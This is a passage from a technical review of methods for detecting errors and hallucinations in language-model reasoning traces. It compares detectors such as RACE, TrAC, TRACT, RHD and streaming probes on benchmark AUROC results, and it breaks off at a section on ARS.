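| Version | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | QwQ-32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| All four components | 77.62 | 79.73 | 81.01 |
| Reasoning consistency only | 74.98 | 79.81 | 79.46 |
| Answer uncertainty only | 74.50 | 76.17 | 78.19 |
| Reasoning–answer alignment only | 68.83 | 67.33 | 69.43 |
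| Internal coherence only | 51.07 | 56.08 | 57.39 |

Reasoning consistency was the strongest single component, and for the 14-billion-parameter model it did slightly better alone than the full RACE sum. Removing it also lowered the AUROC more than removing any other component. Internal coherence alone was only a little better than chance, and removing it lowered the AUROC by at most 0.4 points across the five models in this test. Replacing the attention weights with a plain average over the steps also had little effect, lowering the AUROC by at most 0.6 points.

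Using labelled examples to set the weights of the four components raised RACE's AUROC by varying amounts. The researchers chose the weights on the first 20% of a dataset and tested them on the rest. AUROC rose from 72.30 to 76.82 for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B on NQ-Open, but only from 78.33 to 78.76 for Qwen3-14B on HotpotQA. In all four cases tested, answer uncertainty received no more than 13% of the total weight. This could be because the other components are more informative, or because the answer uncertainty score, *S_AA*, has a wider range.

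Comparing the traces without shortening them worked poorly. Using contradictions between full traces to detect hallucinations gave an AUROC of 48.77 for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B on SQuAD, slightly worse than guessing. In an earlier version of the RACE paper, the researchers added this measure to SINdex, and the AUROC for QwQ-32B on SQuAD fell from 79.16 to 66.19. They attribute the problem to noise in the original traces.

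### What it costs to run

The researchers timed RACE on 100 NQ-Open questions with DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B on one graphics processor. Generating a single output took 30.91 seconds on average, and generating six together took 43.28 seconds. Shortening the traces added 2.10 seconds and scoring them added 0.82, so RACE took about 49% longer than generating one output. SINdex took about 40% longer than generating one output because it needs the same six outputs.

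*How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models* (2026) notes that generating the samples in parallel keeps the delay short, but that each one still requires another full trace. Adding samples helps up to a point, and on NQ-Open both RACE and SINdex performed best with about 11. When Fang and colleagues timed the methods on factual questions with Qwen3-8B, RACE took 1,507 seconds and semantic entropy took 1,141.

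### How the answer enters every component

The answer influences reasoning consistency in two ways, although the measure appears to compare only the traces. The extractor receives the answer and selects steps that lead to it. The attention weights are then larger for the steps that the answer draws on most.

The shortened trace may also include the answer, because the example in the extractor's prompt ends with a step that begins "So the answer is". If the main trace ends with New York City and a sampled trace ends with Washington, D.C., the language-inference model can detect a contradiction from those last steps alone. *S_CC* would then partly measure disagreement between answers, which SINdex already measures.

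The other components also depend on the answer. Answer uncertainty is computed from the answers alone. Reasoning–answer alignment uses a text to predict the sampled answers. That text may already contain the main answer, so the component can amount to checking whether the answers match. Internal coherence depends on which entities the extractor drops, and the extractor has the answer as input when it selects them.

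Shortening the trace may help because it removes noise, as the researchers argue, or because it makes the answer more prominent. The ablations do not separate these explanations. It would help to test an extractor that receives only the question and the trace and leaves out any step that states the answer. In separate tests, Zollicoffer, Vu and colleagues (2026) found in *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* that RACE's performance could change sharply when they altered or removed the final answer.

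The extractor might hide an error. In trace D of the pens example, the working correctly reaches £6 but the model announces £8. The extractor would have to find steps that lead to £8, although the trace has none. Its training does little to prepare it for this case, because the researchers discarded summaries that did not lead to the announced answer.

Information about the answer helps RACE predict wrong answers, but it also makes it harder to credit the results to better judgement of the reasoning. The researchers suggest that RACE can catch cases where consistent answers come from flawed reasoning, but their judge compared only the final answer with the reference. Suppose the main trace contains the two cancelling errors of trace B and the five samples all reason correctly to £6. The step "a quarter of 8 is 3" would contradict the samples, and RACE could rightly raise its risk score, but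 the answer label would count this as a false alarm because the final answer is correct.

In *A Reference-Free Score for Detecting Silent Reasoning Failures in Large Language Models*, Shukla, Mishra and colleagues (2026) propose a way to separate the two kinds of disagreement. Their score compares traces only among samples that share the most common answer, so differences between the traces cannot be due to different answers. It also combines its components with a geometric mean, which multiplies them, so strong agreement cannot make up for an invalid step. With equal weights, three components at 0.9 and one at 0 would have an ordinary average of about 0.68 but a geometric mean of 0. The paper describes the method and a plan for testing it, but does not yet report results from the main study.

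### When the samples share a mistake

Even a perfect comparison of traces would measure only whether they agree. Suppose all six traces for the pens contain the steps "a quarter of 8 is 3" and "8 − 3 = 5". No step contradicts another, all the answers are £5, and the main trace predicts them well. RACE would then give this wrong answer a low risk score, provided the extractor drops few entities. Shukla and colleagues acknowledge that their own score has the same limitation, because repeated traces can share a misconception.

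Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, measured this problem for answers. They compared a model's most probable answer with 15 sampled answers, and called an error self-consistent if all 16 had the same wrong meaning. They then tested detectors on two sets of questions with equal numbers of errors. All the errors were self-consistent in one set, and none were in the other. For Llama-3.1-8B on science questions, semantic entropy had an AUROC of 46.1% on the set with self-consistent errors and 88.2% on the other. The AUROC can fall below chance because the model's answers to a question all agree when it makes a self-consistent error, but sometimes vary when it is right.

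Larger models made fewer inconsistent errors than smaller models, but about as many or slightly more self-consistent errors. These were ordinary chat models with up to 72 billion parameters, so the result may not hold for today's reasoning models.

*Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (Althoubi, 2026) gives more direct evidence on reasoning. Qwen3 models can answer with or without a reasoning trace, so Althoubi could compare the two modes in the same model. The study sampled eight answers per question on five benchmarks and measured the chance that two wrong answers to the same question match. For a question with *n* wrong answers, of which *nₐ* give the answer *a*, this chance is Σₐ *nₐ(nₐ − 1) / n(n − 1)*. If three wrong answers are £5 and two are £8, the chance is (6 + 2)/20, or 0.4.

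Reasoning raised this chance in all ten comparisons, across models of 8 and 32 billion parameters. On MATH-500, a set of competition problems, it rose from 0.38 to 0.51 for the smaller model. The models got fewer questions wrong when they reasoned, so the increase might have come from a change in which questions they got wrong. Althoubi therefore repeated the comparison on questions that a model got wrong at least twice both with and without reasoning. The chance still rose in all nine comparisons that had enough questions.

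Reasoning also made errors less common, but agreement is less useful for finding those that remain. Averaged over the ten comparisons, the share of questions that a model got right in fewer than half of its attempts fell from 37% to 14%.

Althoubi compared answers, so the study does not show whether traces that reach the same wrong answer also contain the same wrong steps. RACE can help only if the steps differ. In the New York City example, the three matching answers came from traces that named different companies, so RACE had an inconsistency to detect. A direct test would use only questions on which all the answers agree, but RACE's published results combine these with questions on which the answers differ.

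Samples from a second model might expose some shared mistakes. Tan and colleagues found that when Qwen2.5-14B made a self-consistent error, Llama-3.1-70B consistently made the same one only 9.6% of the time. RACE draws all its samples from the model it is checking, so it cannot use this difference between models' errors. Comparing traces from two models would take more compute, and a disagreement would not show which model was wrong.

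## Reading confidence and wording along the trace

Comparing several traces can miss a mistake they all share. Other detectors follow how a trace develops from first step to last. Some use the model's token probabilities, so they need white-box access. Others use only the wording, such as how often "maybe" and "perhaps" occur, and work on any trace the operator can see.

### Uncertainty profiles

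A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token, so each position in a trace has its own level of uncertainty. In *Tracing Uncertainty in Language Model "Reasoning"*, Grünefeld, Højer and colleagues (2026) measured this uncertainty in three ways, treated the levels as a series and summarised its shape.

Distributional uncertainty is the entropy of the probabilities for all possible next tokens. Committal uncertainty is *p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is the probability of the token the model chose. It peaks at 0.25, when *p* is 0.5. Epistemic uncertainty estimates how much *p* would change if the model's weights were slightly different. The researchers approximate it with the squared length of the gradient of *p* with respect to all the weights.

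Suppose a trace for the pens question has reached "a quarter of 8 is", and the model gives "2" and "3" a probability of 0.5 each. The committal uncertainty is 0.25 and the entropy is 0.69 nats. If the model still gave "2" a probability of 0.5 but spread the other 0.5 evenly over ten other tokens, the committal uncertainty would still be 0.25, but the entropy would rise to 1.84 nats.

The researchers also computed each measure for the final answer, by measuring at every position how uncertain the model would be about that answer if it had to give it immediately. They summarized each of the resulting six series per trace with five numbers: the averages over the first quarter, the middle half and the last quarter, the slope of a fitted straight line, and how closely the line fits. They then trained a classifier on these 30 numbers to predict which traces led to wrong answers.

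The tests used GSM8K, a set of school math problems, and ProntoQA, a set of small logic puzzles. The table compares the profile, using logistic regression, with Self-Certainty, an earlier score that averages the model's confidence over the whole trace.

| Model | GSM8K: profile | GSM8K: Self-Certainty | ProntoQA: profile | ProntoQA: Self-Certainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 (8B) | 0.783 | 0.491 | 0.799 | 0.566 |
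| Llama 3.2 (1B) | 0.758 | 0.566 | 0.550 | 0.549 |
| Qwen 2.5 (0.5B) | 0.807 | 0.689 | 0.519 | 0.565 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen (1.5B) | 0.786 | 0.703 | 0.672 | 0.615 |
| Qwen 3 (0.6B) | 0.727 | 0.728 | 0.657 | 0.611 |

The shape of the series clearly helped on GSM8K for four of the five models. On ProntoQA, the profile was close to chance for two of them. The models are very small, and the researchers dropped traces that never produced an answer, about 10% of the outputs from the two reasoning models.

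On GSM8K, the AUROC reached 0.801 with only the first 300 tokens of each trace, which suggests an operator could stop a bad attempt early. But school mathematics problems often need only a short trace, so 300 tokens may already cover much of the working.

Uncertainty was generally higher in wrong traces at every stage, except that epistemic uncertainty about the final answer was lower when the answer was wrong. Grünefeld and colleagues suggest that these wrong answers were closer to what the model had seen in training, which would fit the earlier point about common misconceptions.

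The evidence on the shape of the decline is less clear. The paper's abstract associates a steeper fall in uncertainty with correct traces, but its discussion associates a steeper slope with incorrect ones. In Llama 3.1, uncertainty usually followed a straight line more closely in correct traces, but in the reasoning models it did so in incorrect traces. A classifier trained on one model might therefore fail on another.

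A peak in uncertainty also doesn't necessarily mark an error. In one example, Qwen 3 was asked how much more likely one die result was than another. It calculated both probabilities correctly but then used their ratio when the question called for their difference, so it answered 200% instead of 25%. Uncertainty rose at that choice, but the largest peaks came at the start of the trace and at the "Final Answer" heading, where there was no error.

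*U-Space* (Braun, Loose and colleagues, 2026) measures doubt without training a classifier. It uses lists of words that express doubt and certainty to find the corresponding directions in the model's internal states. These directions are used to measure four kinds of doubt at each token: ambiguity, missing information, conflicting evidence and general uncertainty. The overall score multiplies the strength of these signals at the end of the trace by the average entropy of all tokens in the trace. Across three reasoning models and four benchmarks, the score beat established methods, with and without controlling for trace length.

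### Asking for the answer again

An operator can also use a finished trace to test the answer it led to. *TrAC* (Yu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) takes the reasoning body, adds a marker that ends the model's thinking, and appends the words "The final answer is". The model then writes a new answer of at most 16 tokens, always choosing the most probable next token.

This could expose trace D of the pens example, where the working reaches £6 but the model answers £8. Asked again from the same working, the model would probably answer £6, and the mismatch would raise the risk score. In trace C the working ends in £5, so the model would probably repeat £5. The method tests whether the trace supports the answer, and an invalid trace can still support a wrong answer.

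TrAC records whether the two answers match, along with four measures of how probable the new answer's tokens were. It adds 27 numbers describing the uncertainty of the original output, including the average log-probability and entropy in each of eight equal stretches. A logistic regression trained on right and wrong answers combines these into one score.

The researchers compared TrAC with self-consistency, the share of eight sampled outputs that give the most common answer. They tested six reasoning models with about 4 to 14 billion parameters on five mathematics benchmarks. The table gives the average AUROC across the models.

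| Method | GSM8K | MATH500 | Minerva | OlympiadBench | AIME | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uncertainty profile only | 0.855 | 0.819 | 0.704 | 0.843 | 0.726 | 0.789 |
| Repeated answer only | 0.741 | 0.901 | 0.695 | 0.905 | 0.926 | 0.834 |
| TrAC (both) | 0.896 | 0.931 | 0.760 | 0.940 | 0.944 | 0.894 |
| Self-consistency, eight samples | 0.849 | 0.937 | 0.764 | 0.914 | 0.925 | 0.878 |
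| TrAC plus eight samples | 0.902 | 0.962 | 0.794 | 0.954 | 0.965 | 0.916 |

TrAC slightly outperformed self-consistency on average while needing only one full trace. In timing tests with Qwen3-8B, TrAC took 1.02 times as long as generating a single output, and generating eight samples took 2.39 times as long. The comparison is uneven because self-consistency, unlike TrAC, uses no correctness labels. Labels alone do not seem to explain the gap, though, because a classifier trained on features of all eight samples reached only 0.871.

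TrAC also helps detect errors that every sample shares. In 7,485 cases all eight answers matched, and 243 of those answers were wrong. Counting matching answers cannot separate the wrong answers from the right ones in these cases, so its AUROC is 0.5 by definition. Using the repeated answer and its token probabilities gave an AUROC of 0.839.

Other tests show that the method works better when the model sees the right trace. The AUROC of the repeated answer fell from 0.834 to 0.734 when the model saw only the question, and to 0.681 when it saw a trace from elsewhere. Adding the repeated answer to a classifier that used token probabilities, entropy and trace length raised the AUROC from 0.844 to 0.903, so the method captures more than trace length.

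The size of the effect is still puzzling, because a completed trace usually determines its answer, yet the repeated answer matched the original for 87.6% of correct traces and only 24.7% of incorrect ones. Some outputs may have ended before the model stated an answer, which would make a mismatch almost certain. Qwen3-8B solved 79% of the MATH500 problems here, whereas the reasoning models that Althoubi tested on the same benchmark, including Qwen3-8B, each solved about 95% or more with a limit of 32,768 tokens. If many of the errors were unfinished outputs, TrAC would perform worse on finished ones.

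TrAC's advantage also disappeared outside mathematics. Across five model-task combinations involving science questions and date puzzles, the repeated answer averaged 0.685, compared with 0.791 for self-consistency.

### How TRACT scores wording

Token probabilities are often unavailable, but TRACT, the detector that Zollicoffer and colleagues introduced alongside their tests of RACE, needs only the text of the traces. It samples ten traces per question, splits each into steps at blank lines, and deletes the lines that state the final answer. It then computes eleven features in three blocks.

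| Block | Feature | What it measures | Effect on risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coherence | Question rate | question marks per step | raises |
| | Words per step | average length of a step | raises |
| | Plateau fraction | share of steps no longer than the one before | raises |
| Structure | Hedge slope | trend in hedging words from step to step | raises |
| | Colon fraction | share of steps that contain a colon | lowers |
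| | Longest step | words in the longest step | lowers |
| | Maximum step count | steps in the longest of the ten traces | raises |
| | Variance slope | trend in how irregular the step lengths are | raises |
| Content | Middle divergence | difference in vocabulary between traces at the halfway step | raises |
| | Final divergence | difference in vocabulary between traces at the last step | raises |
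| | Entity repetition | share of steps that repeat a capitalised word from the step before | raises |

The question rate is the number of question marks in a trace divided by its number of steps, averaged over the ten traces.

Final divergence compares the words in the last steps of two traces. If the sets of distinct words are *U* and *V*, the pair's divergence is 1 − |*U* ∩ *V*| / |*U* ∪ *V*|, and the final score is the average over all 45 pairs of traces. "The price is £6" and "The price is £5" share three of five distinct words, so their divergence is 1 − 3/5, or 0.4.

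The hedge slope uses a fixed list of words that includes "maybe", "perhaps", "might", "could", "seems" and "however". If step *i* of *T* contains *hᵢ* of these words and its position is *xᵢ = i/T*, the slope is

Σ (*xᵢ* − *x̄*)(*hᵢ* − *h̄*) / Σ (*xᵢ* − *x̄*)²

where *x̄* and *h̄* are the averages. Consider this invented trace:

1. Twelve pens are four lots of three, so they cost £8.
2. A quarter of 8 might be 3.
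3. Maybe it is 2.
4. Perhaps a check helps: 4 × 2 = 8, so 8 − 2 = 6 seems right.

The counts are 0, 1, 1 and 2 at positions 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1, so the slope is 0.75 / 0.3125 = 2.4. Because the feature counts words without dividing by step length, it can also rise just because later steps are longer.

TRACT puts the features on a common scale by subtracting the median and dividing by the spread of the middle half of the values. It limits the results to between −3 and 3, then adds them with fixed, untrained weights of equal size within each block.

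The structure block always counts in full, but a gate multiplies the other two by 1 − α, where α = exp(−(*w* − 28)² / 100) and *w* is the average number of words per step. The gate is there because a question may show confusion in terse notes but may just be part of an explanation in flowing prose. At 28 words per step, α is 1 and the two blocks drop out. At 14, α is about 0.14, so they keep 86% of their weight. At 50, α is below 0.01 and they count almost in full. This does not quite match the gate's purpose, since it switches the blocks off for moderately wordy traces but back on for the wordiest ones.

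Zollicoffer and colleagues tested TRACT on five models, including Gemma-3-27B and GPT-OSS-120B, and measured how well each block worked alone. Averaged across the models, the content block had an AUROC of 0.803 on MATH-500 and 0.675 on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. On CausalT5K, which tests reasoning about causes, the structure block had the highest AUROC, 0.663. Combining all three blocks gave the best or nearly best results on every benchmark.

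The strong result for the content block makes it less clear that TRACT measures how reasoning develops. Two of the block's three features measure agreement among the ten traces, much as RACE does. The last step may also still contain the answer, because TRACT would delete "Final Answer: £6" but keep "8 − 2 = 6".

TRACT's performance also varied a lot between models. Its average AUROC over the four benchmarks ranged from 0.591 for Amazon's Nova Pro to 0.784 for Nemotron-30B. On puzzles about tracking objects as people swap them, it scored 0.446 for Nova Pro, which is worse than guessing. But its scores held up comparatively well when the researchers altered or removed the final answers.

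### Hedging words and trace length

Some words in a reasoning trace predict wrong answers much better than others. Vanhoyweghen, Verbeken and colleagues (2025), in *Lexical Hints of Accuracy in LLM Reasoning Chains*, examined traces from DeepSeek-R1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The models correctly answered about 70% of 4,428 mathematics problems from Omni-MATH and about 9% of 2,088 much harder questions from Humanity's Last Exam.

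For each common word, the researchers divided the accuracy of outputs whose traces contained the word by overall accuracy. Averaged over both models and both benchmarks, this ratio was 0.67 for "guess", 0.70 for "stuck" and 0.72 for "hard". No word was a comparably reliable sign of a right answer.

A general list of hedging words did worse. On Omni-MATH, the correlation between accuracy and the share of sentences with a hedge was −0.24 for DeepSeek-R1 and −0.14 for Claude. On the harder benchmark, the correlations were −0.10 and −0.04.

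The researchers also tried a simple rule that marks an answer as wrong if its trace contains any of the five worst words. They measured it with the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 0 for guessing and 1 for perfect predictions. The rule scored 0.305 on Omni-MATH and 0.215 on Humanity's Last Exam, while the models' stated confidence scored 0.065 and 0.085. The words came from the same two benchmarks, so the rule might do worse on new material. A longer trace is also more likely to contain any given word.

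A detector can use trace length alone, treating longer traces as riskier. On Omni-MATH, accuracy fell by 6.2% for every extra 1,000 words in DeepSeek-R1's traces and by 3% in Claude's. But on Humanity's Last Exam, length had no clear relationship with accuracy.

In *Trace Length is a Simple Uncertainty Signal in Reasoning Models*, Devic, Peale and colleagues (2025) found that length had an AUROC of 0.62 to 0.79 for reasoning models, but only 0.56 to 0.60 for base models. They concluded that reasoning training changes how length relates to correctness. On MATH-500, however, Althoubi found that length's AUROC averaged 0.872 for models that reasoned and 0.878 for those that did not. The highest value came from Gemma-3-27B, which had no reasoning training.

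Althoubi attributes the disagreement to the type of question. Length had an AUROC of 0.757 to 0.965 on open-ended mathematics, where some problems need far more working than others, and 0.521 to 0.798 on multiple-choice questions. Devic and colleagues mostly used knowledge and multiple-choice benchmarks, on which length varies less. Length also transferred badly, with an AUROC 0.079 to 0.220 lower on the other benchmarks than on MATH-500 for each of the eight models.

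Counts of hedging words may partly measure length. For Qwen3-8B on MATH-500, counting words such as "maybe" and "wait" gave an AUROC of 0.807. Once Althoubi statistically removed the effect of length, the AUROC fell to 0.474, slightly below chance.

*Humans Disengage, Reasoning Models Persist* (2026) gives a partial counterexample. In one set of tasks, H-ARC, wrong traces had more hedging per 1,000 characters even after adjusting for length, the model and the question. In another, Cortes, the adjusted difference was too uncertain to interpret. Hedging can therefore carry some information beyond length, though perhaps only on certain tasks.

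### Which methods need correctness labels

Some of these detectors learn from outputs that someone has already marked right or wrong, while others follow fixed rules.

| Method | What it reads | Full traces per question | Trained on correctness labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uncertainty profile (Grünefeld and colleagues) | token probabilities and gradients | 1 | yes |
| TrAC | token probabilities and a repeated answer | 1 | yes |
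| U-Space | internal states and token probabilities | 1 | no |
| Five-word rule (Vanhoyweghen and colleagues) | text | 1 | words chosen with labels |
| TRACT | text | 10 | no |
| Trace length | text | 1 | no |

Labels let a detector adapt to a model, but what it learns may not apply elsewhere. TrAC transferred well between mathematics benchmarks. When the researchers held out each benchmark in turn and trained on the others, the average AUROC was 0.897, about the same as when they trained on the benchmark itself. Transfer from mathematics to other subjects was poor. Althoubi trained a detector on MATH-500 to combine six signals, including length, hedging and agreement among answers. On the four other benchmarks, the detector did no better than agreement alone.

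Fixed rules avoid this problem but assume that each signal either always indicates correctness or always indicates error. That can be false even within one model. In Althoubi's combined detector for Qwen3-8B, a more probable answer counted as evidence of correctness with reasoning off and as evidence of error with reasoning on. TRACT could likewise interpret some signals the wrong way round for some models, which might explain its result for Nova Pro on the swapping puzzles.

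### Symptoms of trouble and errors in logic

These methods measure signs that tend to accompany errors, such as doubt, unusual length or a weakly supported answer, but none of them checks whether one step follows from another. In the invented trace above, the hedge slope of 2.4 would raise TRACT's risk score, even though the hesitation leads to the correct price of £6.

Trace C, which gives a quarter of 8 as 3, is short and contains no hedging, so its hedge slope is 0. If the model was confident in every token, the uncertainty profile would look safe too, and asking the model again would probably return £5. But a reader who checked the arithmetic would see at once that a quarter of 8 is 2.

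*SELFDOUBT* (Pandey, Raghu and Pandey, 2026) tries to distinguish productive from unproductive doubt. Its main signal, the hedge-to-verify ratio, compares expressions of doubt with explicit self-checking, so the check in the fourth step of the hesitant trace would count in that trace's favour. In Yu and colleagues' tests on their mathematics benchmarks, the method had an average AUROC of 0.776, slightly below their uncertainty profile alone. A phrase such as "let me check" shows only that the model wrote about checking, and the check itself may be wrong.

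Symptoms can still help decide which answers a person should review first. Zollicoffer and colleagues describe TRACT this way and say that it is not a proof checker. Vanhoyweghen and colleagues caution that words of doubt may just be more common on harder problems. Symptoms also depend on style. Claude's traces had a more positive tone than DeepSeek-R1's, and a developer could train a model to sound more confident without making its steps more accurate. The studies tested these detectors against answer labels, so they cannot show how often a symptom coincides with an invalid step.

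## Reading the model's internal states as it reasons

Detectors that use wording or token probabilities can miss a confident error like the one in trace C. The computation behind the error might still differ from the computation behind a correct step, and several white-box detectors look for such differences in the model's internal states.

A language model passes each token through a stack of layers, roughly 30 in a model with 7 or 8 billion parameters. Each layer produces a hidden state, a list of several thousand numbers that represents the token and the text before it. The model converts the last layer's hidden state into probabilities for the next token.

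A probe is a small classifier that predicts something from these hidden states. To build one, researchers usually run a model on many questions, record the hidden state at a chosen layer and position, and mark each output as right or wrong. They then fit the classifier to these examples without changing the language model. The simplest probes multiply each number in the hidden state by a learned weight and add up the results. Hidden states differ between models, so each model needs its own probe.

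A probe can predict errors well without showing which information it uses. Hidden states also carry information about the topic, the difficulty of the question and the answer the model is likely to give.

### RHD: changes in the predicted word between layers

*Detection and Mitigation of Hallucination in Large Reasoning Models* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2025) builds on earlier findings that a model's later layers do most of its reasoning, while the earlier ones mainly pass information along. Its detector, RHD (Reasoning Hallucination Detection), measures how much the next-token prediction changes across the later layers. To get a prediction from an intermediate layer, RHD uses the logit lens, which converts that layer's hidden state into token probabilities as if it came from the last layer.

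The score of a step with *n* tokens is

*R = (1/n) Σₜ (1/|J|) Σⱼ JSD(q_last, qⱼ)*

where *J* is a set of later layers, *qⱼ* is the prediction for token *t* from layer *j*, and *q_last* is the prediction from the last layer. JSD is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which compares two probability distributions *P* and *Q* with their average, *M = (P + Q)/2*:

*JSD(P, Q) = ½ Σ P ln(P/M) + ½ Σ Q ln(Q/M)*

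Suppose a trace has reached "a quarter of 8 is". The last layer gives "2" a probability of 0.9 and "3" a probability of 0.1, while an earlier layer gives each of them 0.5. The averages are 0.7 for "2" and 0.3 for "3", and the divergence between the layers is about 0.10. If the two layers agreed, the divergence would be 0. Real scores are far smaller, and the researchers multiply them by 100,000 in their worked example.

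Sun and colleagues interpret a high score as deep reasoning and a low score as shallow pattern matching. To test this, they added an irrelevant remark to each of 300 school mathematics problems and had GPT-4o identify the steps where the remark had misled the model. Those steps had significantly lower scores. This supports the interpretation but does not prove it, since an easy step could also make a prediction settle early.

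The researchers then compared hallucinated traces with truthful ones and built three patterns into the detector:

- **Early fluctuation.** In hallucinated traces, the scores varied more over the first half of the steps. RHD measures this as the standard deviation divided by the mean, so scores of 1, 3, 1 and 3 give 0.5 and four equal scores give 0.
- **Attention to suspect steps.** Late steps in hallucinated traces drew more on earlier steps with unusually low or high scores. For each step in the last quarter of the trace, RHD finds the five earlier steps that receive the most attention and computes the share with such scores.
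- **Spurious verification.** Sometimes a model "checks" a correct step and replaces it with a wrong one. The score of the new step jumps, and its perplexity is also higher than in stable reasoning, although high scores normally go with low perplexity. RHD measures the correlation between the two across the trace.

The final risk score is a weighted sum of these three measures and the average step score. Sun and colleagues chose the weights separately for each model and type of question, and the weights varied widely. For questions that combine several facts, the score for the smaller of their two models used only the attention measure. For the larger model, the average score had a weight of 1, and the attention and correlation measures had weights of 0.1 each. A positive weight on the average means that deeper reasoning raises the risk score, which seems to conflict with the idea that shallow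 reasoning causes hallucination.

### The ReTruthQA data

To test RHD, Sun and colleagues built a dataset called ReTruthQA from mathematics competition questions, graduate-level science questions and questions that combine several facts. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B and its 14-billion-parameter counterpart generated 20 answers to each question.

The researchers then looked for the step at which a trace went wrong. They cut the trace after a given step, had the model continue from there 16 times, and counted the wrong final answers. They labelled a trace as hallucinated only if, from some step onwards, more than 90% of the continuations (at least 15 of 16) ended in a wrong answer. They used binary search to find this step without testing every position. If a model writes "a quarter of 8 is 3" but usually corrects itself afterwards, the trace does not qualify.

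Next, GPT-4o mini removed traces with obviously illogical reasoning, because the researchers wanted errors that could mislead a reader. Two annotators reviewed borderline cases under a time limit of three to eight minutes, depending on the subject. Wrong traces that they accepted counted as hallucinations. The finished dataset has 2,144 traces for 329 questions.

For the main detection test, the researchers kept one hallucinated and one truthful trace per question. The table compares the AUROC of RHD, the sampling-based EigenScore, and trace length alone.

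| Model | Questions | RHD | EigenScore | Trace length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | Mathematics | 0.798 | 0.754 | 0.535 |
| | Science | 0.653 | 0.649 | 0.551 |
| | Several facts | 0.736 | 0.670 | 0.582 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | Mathematics | 0.729 | 0.671 | 0.518 |
| | Science | 0.765 | 0.615 | 0.581 |
| | Several facts | 0.726 | 0.672 | 0.597 |

RHD does more than measure length here. But GPT-4o, which only read the traces, did better on science questions for the smaller model, scoring 0.705. The samples were also small, with at most 57 pairs of traces in mathematics.

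RHD did much worse when other researchers tested it on Qwen3-8B. The ARS team, which developed a competing detector, rebuilt RHD from its description and measured AUROCs between 50.5% and 57.6% on four datasets. They reused weights that Sun and colleagues had fitted to another model, which may have put RHD at a disadvantage. Fang and colleagues, who also present a rival to RHD, used the official code and got between 58.1% and 64.2%. The two papers share an author. Even so, the results suggest that RHD needs new weights for each model, and that its original scores may be partly due to the persuasive errors selected for ReTruthQA.

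### Streaming detection: has the reasoning gone wrong yet?

RHD scores a finished trace. In *Streaming Hallucination Detection in Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Lu, Pan and colleagues (2026) use probes to follow a trace while the model is still writing it. They treat each sentence as a step and give it two scores. The step-level score estimates whether the sentence introduces an error or an unsupported claim, and the prefix-level score estimates whether the reasoning so far is on the wrong track.

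The two can differ, as in this invented trace, where 1 marks a problem:

| Step | Step label | Prefix label |
|---|---|---|
| Twelve pens cost £8. | 0 | 0 |
| A quarter of 8 is 3. | 1 | 1 |
| 8 − 3 = 5. | 0 | 1 |
| But 4 × 2 = 8, so a quarter of 8 is 2. | 0 | 0 |
| 8 − 2 = 6. | 0 | 0 |

The subtraction in the third step is correct, but it relies on the earlier mistake. The fourth step puts the reasoning back on track.

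The step-level probe takes as input a weighted average of the hidden states within the sentence. The last token counts about 2.7 times as much as the first, because later tokens reflect more of the sentence. Lu and colleagues avoid averaging over the whole trace because each new step would make up a smaller and smaller share of the average.

The prefix-level probe takes the same average and the step-level score as input. Its training gives extra weight to the last step and adds a penalty for missing a step-level alarm. When the step-level score *s* is above the prefix-level score *p*, the penalty is *(s − p)² × s²*. Weak alarms therefore add little: the penalty is about 0.20 for *s* = 0.9 and *p* = 0.4, but only 0.008 for *s* = 0.3 and *p* = 0. The penalty doesn't apply when *p* is above *s*, and the prefix-level score can fall again after a correction.

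The data consist of about 200,000 steps from three models, on questions that combine several facts and on a mixed set of hard reasoning tasks. The table gives the AUROC as a percentage. The last column uses the prefix-level score at the end of the trace to judge the whole output.

| Model | Step-level | Prefix-level, all steps | Prefix-level, final step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 87.8 | 87.3 | 72.7 |
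| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 86.7 | 88.0 | 81.1 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 93.3 | 88.0 | 92.2 |

Hidden states seem to carry more information than the model's confidence. For the Llama model, a step-level probe using only token-probability statistics reached 74.7%, compared with 87.8% for the probe on hidden states.

The detector's final judgement is weaker for the Llama model. It classified 78% of the model's outputs correctly, but about 73% of the final answers were wrong, so flagging every answer would have been about 73% accurate. Early warnings are also unreliable. At the standard threshold, the step-level probe detected only about a third of the errors in the first third of the Llama traces, compared with over 80% in the last third. In the examples Lu and colleagues examined, the prefix-level score rose quickly after an error but fell only after several correct steps.

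Claude Sonnet 4.5 first classified the final answer as right or wrong, then used that result to label the steps. If the answer was wrong, it had to find where the reasoning went wrong. The researchers discarded any trace whose last prefix label did not match the correctness of the answer. Experts reviewed 5% of the remaining data and agreed with more than 96% of the labels.

These rules tie the labels to the answer. Trace B would need a last prefix label of 0 because its answer of £6 is right, even though it contains two errors that cancel out. The researchers removed unexplained recoveries only when they followed a long run of steps labelled as wrong, typically five or more, so trace B could stay in the data. Trace D would need a last label of 1 although all its working is sound. The prefix-level score at the end of a trace is therefore trained to predict the answer label. The step labels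 are closer to process labels, but the labeller's knowledge of the answer may have influenced them too.

### When the full trace gets in the way

The ARS researchers tested whether probes detect hallucinations better when the model has written out its reasoning. They used TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions that invite common misconceptions. They took the same answers from Qwen3-8B, recorded their hidden states with and without the reasoning trace before them, and trained probes on each layer. Including the trace had mixed effects and sometimes made detection worse. This fits what Cheng and colleagues found for detectors that score the answer.

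A trace adds a lot of text that has little to do with whether the answer is true. Fang and colleagues had people label 4,355 steps from Qwen3-8B's attempts at a mathematics competition, AIME 2024. Of these steps, 27% were informative, 24% contributed nothing specific to the problem, and 49% contained something that a later step expressed more fully.

To deal with this, ARS keeps the whole trace but trains a new representation of the answer, while REDE removes most of the steps.

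### ARS: disturbing the model before it answers

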